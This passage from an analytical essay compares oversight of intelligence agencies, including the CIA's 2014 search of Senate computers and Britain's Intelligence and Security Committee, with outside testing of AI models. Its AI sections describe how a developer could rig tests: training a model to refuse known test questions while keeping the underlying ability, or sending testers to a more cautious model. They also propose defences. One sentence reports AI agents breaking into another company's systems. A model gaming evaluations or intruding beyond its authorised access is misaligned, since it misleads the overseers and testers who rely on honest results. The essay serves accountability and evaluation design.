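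The critics included people sympathetic to secrecy. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, told the Anchorage Daily News that Congress had been "far too deferential to the president" over classification. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said that members did not have disclosure in "their conscious tool kit". Wyden credited Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed the programme through leaks, with starting the debate that he himself had failed to start.

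The critics have the better case on section 8, though the senators' refusal to break the rules on their own is defensible. Officials knew what Wyden and Udall thought but could ignore them with little political risk, because voters did not know what the disagreement was about. The dissent of an overseer bound to secrecy remains a private opinion unless someone other than the overseen body can release the facts behind it. Here, only a majority of the committee or of the Senate could lawfully do so. An AI tester whose contract lets the developer block its conclusions may have nobody to appeal to.

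### What changed after June 2013

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. Snowden, who had supplied the order, later cited "a continuing litany of lies from senior officials to Congress" as a reason for acting, and Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that Clapper's testimony had played a part.

Within about three weeks, 26 senators had signed a letter questioning Clapper about the collection. In his public reply, he agreed that it was "highly unfortunate" that the programme had come out through a leak (Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2013)). Wyden and Udall, now able to answer him openly, said that intelligence leaders had been asked to show the programme's unique value, had failed to, and kept citing the same two cases (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden and Udall* (2013)). They had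 told Holder essentially the same thing in 2012, but now other people could check it.

The leak also made it possible to challenge the programme in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within days. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection under that section the following month.

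It is less certain that an earlier disclosure would have stopped the collection sooner. In July 2013, after the programme became public, the House still voted 217 to 205 against cutting off its funding. But in 2011 the Senate had renewed the law for four years without publicly debating what it allowed, and according to Wyden, many senators did not know what that was.

### Wyden's warnings in 2026

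Wyden still has to warn the public without disclosing what worries him. On 4 February 2026 he released a short letter to CIA director John Ratcliffe, drawing attention to a classified letter in which Wyden had expressed "deep concerns about CIA activities". *Wyden Expresses “Deep Concerns about CIA Activities” in Classified Letter* (2026), a release from his office, gives no further details. Common Dreams (2026) reports that he told HuffPost this was as much as he was allowed to do. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the committee's vice chair, said that Warner shared many of the concerns and had raised them with Ratcliffe.

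*Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This*, written for Forever Wars by a reporter who had covered the Snowden disclosures, argued that "the vaguer Ron Wyden is, the worse things are". Wyden's record on section 215 is a reason to take the letter seriously. But the letter did not tell readers whether the activities were at home or abroad, or what they might ask their representatives to do about them.

Wyden can now say more about surveillance law. The 2015 reform requires the government to review significant opinions of the surveillance court for declassification and publish what it can. In March 2026 the court issued a ruling that, according to WIRED, criticised the way analysts searched for Americans' messages in intercepted data. The government missed the September deadline for publishing it (Baratta 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Wyden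 and Senator Adam Schiff then accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by 6 November (VPNLab.io 2026, *Senators*). In 2011 Wyden could not have named a secret ruling or pointed to a missed deadline. Publication still depends on the director of national intelligence and the attorney general, who are also responsible for the surveillance that the court criticised.

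## The CIA's 2014 search of Senate computers, and what developers can see of model tests

While Wyden and Udall were hinting at the phone-records programme, staff of the same Senate committee were investigating the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They had clearances, several years, and more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and memos, which was much more than Rockefeller had to work with in 2003. But they had to read those pages on a computer network that the CIA owned and ran, and in January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of it where the staff kept their own work.

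### The arrangement of 2009

In *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech to the Senate, Feinstein (2014) traced the investigation to a December 2007 newspaper story revealing that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its first interrogations. Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, assured the committee that written cables described the sessions adequately, and let it read them. Two committee staff members spent months reading the cables and found conditions far harsher than the CIA had described. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

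The committee wanted the CIA to deliver the documents to the Senate, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, offered instead to make them available in a secure building in northern Virginia, and the two sides settled the terms by letter. On 2 June the committee asked for a stand-alone system with its own drive. The only CIA staff with access to the drive would be technicians, who could not share what they saw with colleagues unless the committee agreed. Panetta accepted this limit two days later. He added that CIA staff would need to use the wider network to load documents, and that the two staffs could resolve any remaining security concerns.

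The CIA and the Senate committee never signed a fuller agreement. According to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), an internal review of the later search, the CIA did not build the separate network that the letters described. It put the documents in one database, used permissions to control who could open each one, and let its technicians see everything. Counterintelligence officers monitored the Senate side continuously, as they did other CIA systems. Although the letters had promised Senate staff a private workspace, at each login they had to accept a warning that the CIA might monitor their use and that they had "no expectation of privacy".

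CIA contractors read every page several times before releasing it. The documents came without an index, so the Senate staff asked for a search tool, and the CIA installed one made by Google. A fault in the tool's settings let the staff reach files that the CIA had not meant to release. The CIA did not fix the fault until April 2013.

### Documents that vanished in 2010

In May 2010 the staff noticed they could no longer open some documents. Feinstein said CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed technical contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She eventually learned that the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May.

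According to the CIA's review, the agency removed 926 documents in May because it had released them by mistake, before anyone had checked whether the president might claim executive privilege, his right to withhold some internal deliberations from Congress. The White House then checked the documents, and the CIA returned most of them.

A clerical mistake is plausible, but as Feinstein pointed out, the CIA could not have corrected it this way if the documents had been in the Senate. The CIA's head of congressional affairs apologised on 17 May, and the CIA and the White House counsel promised no more unauthorised access or removals.

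### The Panetta review

Panetta had asked CIA officers to summarise the documents going to the Senate. In 2010, committee staff used the search tool to find drafts of these summaries, later known as the "Panetta review". Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged significant CIA wrongdoing. The staff printed and copied them, as they did with other important documents. Some were marked "deliberative" or "privileged", but so were other papers that the CIA had intentionally given the committee. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the network, and Feinstein did not know exactly when or why.

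The drafts became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed parts of the committee's 6,300-page study. According to Feinstein, the drafts agreed with some of the findings the CIA now rejected. Her staff worried the CIA might remove or destroy this evidence, so they took a printed portion, blacked out the names and locations that CIA reviewers would have removed, and moved it to a safe in a Senate office building.

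The committee's position is weakest on the removal of documents. The 2009 letters required CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the building, but the committee's staff checked these themselves. Feinstein argued that no law prevented the staff from removing them and that the staff had kept to the spirit of the agreement. The staff had good reason to distrust the CIA after 2010, but they still bypassed a step the committee had accepted.

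In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete review. It refused in early January 2014.

### The searches of January 2014

By then a CIA lawyer suspected that the Senate staff already had the summaries. The committee had asked for them by name, and one staff member had spoken of having seen "the real response". The lawyer also thought that a draft of the Senate study echoed their wording, which Feinstein denied. Three searches followed:

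1. On about 9 January, CIA technicians acting for the agency's lawyers used their administrator rights to look for the summaries by file name. They found copies on drives belonging to the committee's majority staff.
2. The lawyers then asked counterintelligence officers to check stored monitoring data for signs that Senate staff had opened or printed the files. One email insisted that this was "not a fishing expedition".
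3. On 14 January John Brennan, who now ran the CIA, learned of this work and ordered it to stop. The CIA's Office of Security nevertheless started its own inquiry the next day. It ran a keyword search through all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them.

Brennan told Feinstein about the search on 15 January and proposed a joint investigation, which the committee declined. She sent him 12 questions, including who had authorised the search and on what legal basis. By March he had not answered them.

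On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department. He suggested they might have exploited a software flaw to obtain the summaries, which could be a crime. He had been chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention programme, and the Senate study named him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his referral "a potential effort to intimidate this staff".

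She made the dispute public on the Senate floor on 11 March 2014. In *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee*, Wyden (2014) added that the CIA had recently told a court that the staff's work on these computers was "the property of the Committee". Brennan dismissed the allegation of hacking, saying "We wouldn't do that", as quoted in VICE News' *The CIA Just Admitted That It Spied on the US Senate*.

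### The inspector general's finding and the board's

The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, had opened an investigation in January. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), dated 31 July, found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the majority staff's drives or caused others to do so. The technicians also showed "a lack of candor" in interviews. The referral of the Senate staff to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. The department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

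PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014) said Brennan's defiance "quickly collapsed". ABC News' *CIA Apologizes for Searching Senate Intel Committee Computers* (2014) reported that the CIA apologised and that Brennan set up an accountability board led by Evan Bayh, a former member of the Senate committee.

The board disagreed with the inspector general about what the two sides had agreed in 2009. The full CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that the letters had created a common understanding that only technicians could enter the Senate drives, and only to run the network. The board thought that no such understanding covered a suspected security breach. It noted that CIA staff had often searched the Senate side for misplaced CIA documents, sometimes at the request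 of Senate staff. It therefore considered whether the five employees had acted unreasonably, decided that they had not, and recommended no discipline. The CIA (2015) published this conclusion on 14 January and accepted it. Bayh called the reading of five Senate emails "clearly inappropriate", but said it was a mistake for which none of the five employees was responsible.

The board Brennan chose was poorly placed to judge the CIA. Three of its five members were senior career CIA officers. A fourth, Bob Bauer, had been the White House counsel who promised Feinstein in 2010 that the intrusions would stop. The board cited the 2010 removals as a sign that the CIA believed such searches were permissible. It also examined only the five people the inspector general had named, so nobody faced discipline for the email search, which the Office of Security had ordered. Feinstein listed these and other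 objections in a 15-point rebuttal.

The inspector general's reading of the letters is more convincing. Panetta had written that only technicians would have access to the Senate drive unless the committee agreed otherwise, and that the two staffs would resolve security concerns together. The CIA searched the drive before telling the committee.

### The CIA's case

The CIA did have a security problem to investigate. The network held the real names of officers and informants and the locations of secret prisons, which the law required the agency to protect. The Senate drives held copies of documents that the agency had not knowingly released. Someone inside the CIA might have leaked them, although a contractor who investigated found no evidence of this. Officials also wanted to be certain before accusing the Senate of anything, and the senior lawyer repeatedly told the searchers to avoid the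 Senate staff's own work.

But the CIA could have asked the committee how it had obtained the summaries. It already knew of an innocent explanation, because Senate staff had obtained another privileged document in April 2013, when the search tool was still faulty, and had agreed to destroy it. In her rebuttal, Feinstein also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the lawyer who ordered the first search had presented the CIA's official response to the Senate study, and the summaries contradicted that response. Security concerns could justify finding out where the files were and how they had got there, but it is much harder to see why they required a search of every email.

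### What an AI developer can see

When an outside team tests an unreleased model, the model usually stays on the developer's computers. The tester's software sends each question over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The developer's server decrypts the question, runs the model and returns an answer. The developer can therefore record each question, who sent it and when, and the model's reply. It can easily tell which traffic comes from testers, because it gave them their accounts and the model has few other outside users.

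The developer does not automatically see how the testers grade the answers or what they conclude. But it can grade the answers itself, and the order of the questions shows which risks the testers are pursuing.

A developer could use this information in several ways:

- **Training on the questions.** If the developer trains the model on questions from a test, later scores on the same test no longer measure its general ability. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer wants a low score. It could train the model to refuse those particular questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. This could happen by accident if test records ended up in a large pool of training data.
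- **Preparing a reply.** A developer that sees the failures as they happen can fix the examples a report is likely to quote, or draft a rebuttal before the testers have finished their analysis.
- **Treating testers differently.** The server could send a tester's questions to a more cautious version of the model, or apply stricter filters to that account.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates a developer that cheats in a related way. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's real response to a query and sometimes its response to a different input. Another program, acting as the auditor, had to tell which responses were honest. The researchers varied how many queries the auditor could make, how large it was and how much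 of the classifier's internal calculation it could see. Access to the internals was decisive, and the earliest layers of calculation helped most, probably because they are closest to the original input.

This suggests that a tester who can only ask a model questions may not make up for the lack of internal access by asking more questions. But the experiment used small classifiers, which are much simpler than frontier models. It shows how an auditor might detect cheating and doesn't measure how often developers cheat.

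### Evidence that developers watch testers

The evidence of the CIA's search includes an inspector general's report and an apology. The evidence about AI developers shows only that they can monitor tests and are advised to do so. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of testers' queries, and that both sides log and review sessions. They report no case of a developer using such records to train on a test or undermine its findings, but this is weak reassurance because their workshops dealt with the risks that testers pose to developers.

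Some testing and investigation also takes place on the developer's premises. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. This arrangement gave OpenAI a chance to observe the researchers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed researchers who had dealt with an outside evaluator, but that isn't evidence that it monitored the evaluator's tests.

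The testing organisation METR has described in detail how it protects developers' secrets. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that evaluation see the model's answers. The description, last updated in February 2026, does not cover what developers may do with records of METR's tests.

### Why developers keep logs

Developers have good reasons to record what outsiders do with an unreleased model. If someone uses a tester's stolen password, the developer can't tell them from the tester until the pattern of use changes. Someone can also copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. Hurel and colleagues rate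 distillation as a medium risk even when testers can only ask the model questions.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, including its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Logs can help a company identify the account that leaked the weights and close it, but they cannot recover the weights.

Testers often want the developer to see some of their work, too. If they find a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, the developer needs the exact prompt to fix the problem. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require testers to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. This is sensible when a test is meant to help the developer improve its safeguards, but a test meant to check the developer's claims is weaker if the developer sees the questions and answers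 early.

### Protections and their limits

The simplest protection is a **no-logging promise**, in which the developer agrees not to store prompts and answers, or to keep them only briefly. The server still has to read each prompt to run the model, and the tester normally cannot check what happens to the prompt afterwards. An exception for security investigations could also leave the promise with little effect. The CIA agreed that the Senate staff's work was off limits, but its monitoring system saved nearly everything they did.

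In **testing on government systems**, the developer supplies a copy of the model, and the government runs it on computers the developer cannot watch. The American testing centre does some of its work on classified systems, which can also protect questions about weapons that would be dangerous to publish. But the developer must trust the government with its most valuable asset, and the government needs enough computing power to run it. If the developer's engineers have to operate the model on site, they may see the test anyway. Classification can also make it harder to publish the results.

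**Secure enclaves** are meant to protect both sides. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A test in one could work like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that it is the right one.
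3. The developer sends the model's weights and the tester sends the questions, both in encrypted form. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed results, such as an overall score.

The enclave hides the tester's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can use them reliably at scale. As of January 2026, enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker, and the tester needs a way to confirm that the developer has loaded the model it intends to release. If the enclave releases only a score, the tester will have difficulty investigating a strange answer, but giving the tester full answers reveals more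 about the model.

Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves mainly to stop testers from stealing or leaking a model. A developer could use an enclave for that purpose and still read every test question, so the contract would need to specify whether the enclave also hides the test from the developer.

**Held-back test sets** need no special hardware. The tester keeps some questions off the developer's servers until the final test, then compares the results with those from questions used before. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of the old questions about a dangerous subject but 40 per cent of equally difficult new ones. The developer may have trained it to refuse the old questions, but the gap would not prove bad faith, because ordinary safety training might have covered similar examples. The new questions lose much of their value once the tester has sent them to the developer's server, and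 replacing them is slow if each one takes a specialist hours to write and check.

The accountability board's recommendations would suit AI testing well, despite the board's flaws. It recommended a signed agreement for every shared network, stating who owns the network, who may monitor it and what happens after a suspected breach. It also advised the CIA not to give one officer both operational control and legal oversight of such a programme. A developer could apply the same principle by having a security team hold the test logs, barring the people who train the model from reading them, and telling the tester whenever anyone opens them. This would preserve most of the security benefit, but the tester would still depend on the developer to follow the rules unless an outsider could inspect the record of who opened the logs.

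## Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee: a watchdog dependent on the government it watches

The Senate committee that clashed with the CIA in 2014 at least had its own staff. The Cabinet Office has paid the staff of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee since 1994. That department supports the Prime Minister and contains two of the bodies the committee oversees. Ministers also control much of what the committee may see and publish.

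### How the committee works

The Prime Minister nominates the members, so each House can reject a candidate but cannot substitute one of its own. Once appointed, members are fairly secure. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, they normally serve until the end of the Parliament, only a vote of their own House can remove them, and they choose their chair. In July 2020, Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition members' votes. The party expelled him from its parliamentary group, but he remained chair.

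The committee may examine a particular operation if the Prime Minister agrees that it is over and of significant national interest, or if the Prime Minister asks it to. The agencies must then supply whatever the committee requests unless a cabinet minister blocks it. A minister can withhold information on national security grounds to protect sources, methods, operations or a foreign government's secrets, and can also withhold anything it would be proper to keep from an ordinary parliamentary committee. The *Justice and Security Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) call the power over sensitive information "widely drawn" but say ministers are expected to use it "sparingly". The committee may also examine an operation using information an agency volunteers, but then the agency decides what to hand over.

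The agencies check each report for errors and ask for cuts. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee makes them justify every cut. If an agency will not accept a refusal, its head must come and argue the case. The Prime Minister then makes the final decision, and asterisks mark the cuts in the published text.

The act sets no deadline for any of this. The committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023 and was still clearing it in March 2025. The 2024 election caused part of the delay, because the committee's members lose their posts whenever Parliament dissolves. Britain had no committee from 30 May to 16 December that year. In 2019 Boris Johnson did not clear a report on Russian interference before the December election, and it appeared only the following July.

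### The 2013 statement on GCHQ

In June 2013 newspapers working from Snowden's documents reported that GCHQ had obtained private communications through PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from American internet companies. This raised the suspicion that GCHQ had used the Americans to get round the British requirement for a warrant. On 17 July, about six weeks after the first reports and three weeks after its new powers took effect, the committee announced that the allegation was "unfounded".

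According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Statement on GCHQ’s Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* (2013), GCHQ supplied, at the committee's request, lists of the people in Britain and the British nationals it had monitored in this way, the email addresses and other identifiers it had asked about, and the warrants that covered them. The committee chose which of the resulting intelligence reports to read, questioned GCHQ's director and discussed PRISM with the NSA. It found that a minister had already signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ sought information from the United States.

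But GCHQ had compiled the lists, and the statement describes no independent search for cases missing from them. The finding on warrants also covers only information that GCHQ had asked for, not anything the NSA might have passed on unprompted. Although the committee was satisfied that GCHQ had met its statutory duties, it said it still had to examine how the surveillance laws fitted with the Human Rights Act.

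Without dwelling on these limits, William Hague, the foreign secretary, said that the committee had "cleared GCHQ", according to the Foreign Office's *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ*. American officials had used the briefings of the Gang of Eight in much the same way, although the British committee had at least published a conclusion that Hague could cite.

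In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that the arrangements for receiving PRISM material had breached human rights law until December 2014 because the government had kept the privacy safeguards secret. The tribunal did not find that GCHQ had avoided the warrant requirement, so the ruling did not contradict the committee's narrow finding. But the committee had told ministers that GCHQ had acted legally before it finished examining the law. It continued that work in a broader inquiry into privacy and security, announced in October 2013, which held some hearings in public. The inquiry's 2015 report helped bring about a new surveillance law in 2016.

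In *Counter-terrorism*, published in May 2014, the Home Affairs Committee, an ordinary committee of the House of Commons, wrote that it did not believe the system of oversight was "effective". It cited two earlier inquiries by the Intelligence and Security Committee that had gone wrong. One had reassured the public that MI5 had not sought to investigate two of the July 2005 London bombers when they turned up on the edge of another case, but it later emerged that MI5 had kept them under surveillance for more than a year. The other had cleared MI5 of collusion in torture, a conclusion that a High Court judge then undermined.

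The Home Affairs Committee wanted the Commons to elect its share of the intelligence committee's members, and wanted the chair to come from the largest opposition party. It had its own interest in the matter, since it also wanted to question the head of MI5. It also overstated the access of the committees in Congress, crediting them with "total access" to classified material, which Rockefeller did not have. Its staffing figures are more useful. The British committee had eight staff and a part-time investigator, compared with 36 staff for its counterpart in the House of Representatives and 45 for the one in the Senate.

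### The detainee reports of 2018

In December 2013 the government asked the intelligence committee to take up the questions left unanswered by an abandoned inquiry into whether Britain had been involved in the mistreatment of detainees after the September 11 attacks. The committee, by then chaired by Dominic Grieve, a former attorney general, went through about 40,000 documents and published two reports on 28 June 2018.

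Euronews (2018) reported that the committee found 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew of or suspected mistreatment, and 198 in which they received intelligence from detainees whose mistreatment they knew of or should have suspected. In 28 cases the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition, the secret transfer of a detainee to another country outside any legal process. In three cases they had offered to help pay for it.

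The committee had also wanted to question the officers who dealt with detainees at the time, but the government refused. Grieve and his colleagues decided they could not complete a credible inquiry on the terms offered, so they stopped and published what they had. The documents could show that an officer knew a prisoner was being beaten, but they were much less likely to show what his superiors had told him or why he carried on.

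The committee can take evidence on oath but cannot make anyone attend. In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether it would legislate to let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence staff who misled it. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, said it valued the committee's "independent and robust oversight" and pointed to the access that the 2013 act was designed to provide.

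### The dispute with the Cabinet Office

In 2013, Parliament extended the committee's remit to two units of the Cabinet Office, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. The committee's staff now worked for a department they were supposed to help oversee. Ministers agreed that the staff should leave the Cabinet Office, but moving them to Parliament proved impractical. The Cabinet Office promised safeguards in the meantime.

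According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, officials "completely ignored" those promises in later years and put its staff under "exceptional pressure". It does not say what the pressure consisted of, so outsiders cannot judge that charge. The figures on resources are easier to assess:

| | 2013 arrangements | Latest figures in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's staff posts | 15.1 | 9 (2024/25) |
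| Committee's annual budget | £1.84 million | £1.363 million (2025/26) |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | just over 100 | more than 233 |

In March 2024 the members voted unanimously to set up an independent office. The deputy prime minister agreed to 15 extra posts shortly before that year's election, but officials did not act on the agreement in time. On 1 May 2025 the new chair, Lord Beamish, went public, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) said the safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled". Officials confirmed the extra posts in writing twelve days later. The committee had been asking since January, so the publicity probably helped.

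The independent office has taken longer. In December 2025 the committee said that ministers accepted the need for one but it would probably require an amendment to the 2013 act. The subject came up again in the Commons two months later, when Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, confirmed that the department's "dominant role" had been a concern when he was chair.

In February 2026 the Commons demanded government papers about Lord Mandelson and gave the committee the additional job of deciding which passages the government may black out on grounds of national security or international relations. The committee agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office and approved the first proposed cut on 5 March (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). In November the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary told Beamish that more papers were on the way (Little, 2026). Unlike with its own reports, the committee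 decides what to cut from these papers, though the Cabinet Office still prepares them.

### How overseers may come to think like insiders

Overseers could reach mild findings because they identify with insiders, even when they have enough evidence to criticise an agency. The best-known description of how access to secrets affects people comes from Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he recalls warning Henry Kissinger about this effect in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become national security adviser and receive clearances above Top Secret.

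Ellsberg told him that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the information. Within a few weeks he would get used to having it and start to think everyone else was a fool. When an expert without the clearances spoke to him, he would wonder what that person would say if they knew what he knew, and stop listening. He would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world". It would take him two or three years to notice how much the secret material left out or got wrong.

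This is one man's recollection, published more than thirty years later, and Ellsberg was talking about an official who makes policy. The effect could do more damage to an overseer, who needs outsiders to challenge the agency's account. It might also explain some of the distance between the intelligence committee and its critics. Rifkind declined to give evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, and the intelligence committee often says that only it can scrutinise the agencies effectively. That claim is largely true, because other committees cannot routinely see the documents, but it makes outside criticism easy to dismiss.

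The way members are chosen may favour people already inclined to trust the agencies. Rifkind had been foreign secretary, the minister responsible for GCHQ and MI6, and Lord Butler, another member in 2013, had been head of the civil service. *Accountability of the security and intelligence services* (2018) gives the members' average age under Rifkind as 63 and calls them "overwhelmingly male". People with such careers know which documents to ask for, as the GCHQ inquiry showed, but they have also spent years relying on the agencies and may find it hard to imagine being misled by them.

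Regular contact can have a similar effect. The clearest British example is Sir Mark Waller, a retired judge who was then the part-time Intelligence Services Commissioner, a post separate from the committee. He too had looked into the PRISM allegation. When the Home Affairs Committee asked how he had satisfied himself that GCHQ had not circumvented the law, he agreed that he had gone there, had a discussion and accepted what he heard. He said that after a year and a half of inspections he had "a very good idea as to what the ethos of this agency is". He later wrote that he had met several senior officials, including a GCHQ lawyer, and questioned the agency's head, but everyone he listed worked for GCHQ.

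Overseers may also go easy on an agency for fear that it will stop confiding in them. This is plausible where the agency volunteers the information, but hard to observe, since a member who held back for this reason would be unlikely to admit it. By contrast, Grieve's committee gave up the chance of further evidence in 2018 because the conditions were too restrictive.

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, sorted American overseers into four types in *Ostriches, Cheerleaders, Skeptics, and Guardians* (2008). Ostriches prefer not to look, cheerleaders promote the agencies, skeptics distrust whatever the agencies do, and guardians both support and criticise them. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few senators who dealt with the CIA in the 1950s, was an ostrich by his own account, saying in 1956 that there were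 things about its work he "would rather not have" to know.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, put less weight on attitudes. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she argued that members of Congress neglect intelligence because few voters reward the work, and that Congress weakens its intelligence committees by giving other committees control of the agencies' budgets and limiting how long members can serve. The Senate had capped service on its intelligence committee at eight years, partly to stop members getting too close to the agencies, but dropped the cap in 2004 after complaints that members had to leave just as they had learned the job.

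Overseers who serve for a long time do not always become insiders. Wyden had been on the Senate committee for ten years when he warned about the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. Beamish had served for eight when he attacked the Cabinet Office, as he told the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters*. Perhaps both had passed the stage at which, according to Ellsberg, secrets impress people most.

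Beamish's protest is weaker evidence against insider identification than it looks, because he was defending the committee itself. Feinstein, who had defended the NSA's collection of phone records, likewise publicly criticised the CIA in 2014 after it searched her staff's computers. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee in the early 1980s and had generally been well disposed towards the CIA, was furious in 1984 to discover how little it had told him about its mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Overseers who trust an agency's judgment can still react strongly when someone interferes with their own position. The detainee reports are better evidence against insider identification, because in them the committee criticised what the agencies had done to other people.

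### Deference or lack of power

The committee investigated rendition twice, which allows a rough comparison. In 2007 it largely cleared the agencies, but a court case brought by Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee, then revealed documents that the agencies had not given the committee. In 2018, with far more documents, the committee reached severe conclusions about the same period. Both times, the Prime Minister had nominated the members and the Cabinet Office employed the staff, so the fuller evidence is the most obvious reason for the change. This suggests that the earlier failure was due more to a lack of information than to a reluctance to criticise.

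The comparison is imperfect because criticism had also become safer. By 2018 the government had paid compensation to former detainees, and that May it apologised to a Libyan couple for Britain's part in their rendition. Lack of information also doesn't fully excuse the committee in 2007. It could have been more careful about reassuring the public when it couldn't check whether the agencies had given it everything.

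Deference better explains the 2013 statement. The committee had new legal powers and detailed records, and it did not have to announce a conclusion before examining the law. It could have issued a shorter statement saying that it had found warrants for the requests GCHQ disclosed and was still looking at the rest. That would have been just as quick to write and harder for Hague to use.

On the whole, lack of power explains more of the record. Ministers kept the witnesses away in 2018, and the Cabinet Office cut the committee's posts while the agencies grew. The two explanations also overlap. The committee said in its latest annual report that it had too few posts to bring in the technical specialists it needed. Without them, even a sceptical member would often have had to take the agencies' word.

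## Do inspectors who depend on the inspected go easy on them? Evidence from audits and banks

The history of one British committee cannot show how its members would have behaved if they had depended less on the government. Economists have tested a similar question with pollution auditors in India, and psychologists have tested whether people trust information more when they believe it is secret. The evidence from American banks is less rigorous, but a bank examiner's position is more like a model tester's.

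Inspectors can depend on the body they inspect for pay, access or both. They depend on it for pay if it provides their income or can cut it off, and for access if they need its consent or cooperation to do their work. Government model testers receive a public salary, but they cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

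The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

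Working with the regulator, the researchers selected 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of them for a different system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
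3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

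### How many violations the auditors hid

The pattern is clearest in the readings for airborne dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit. Auditors could make up a figure just below the limit at no cost, and it let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

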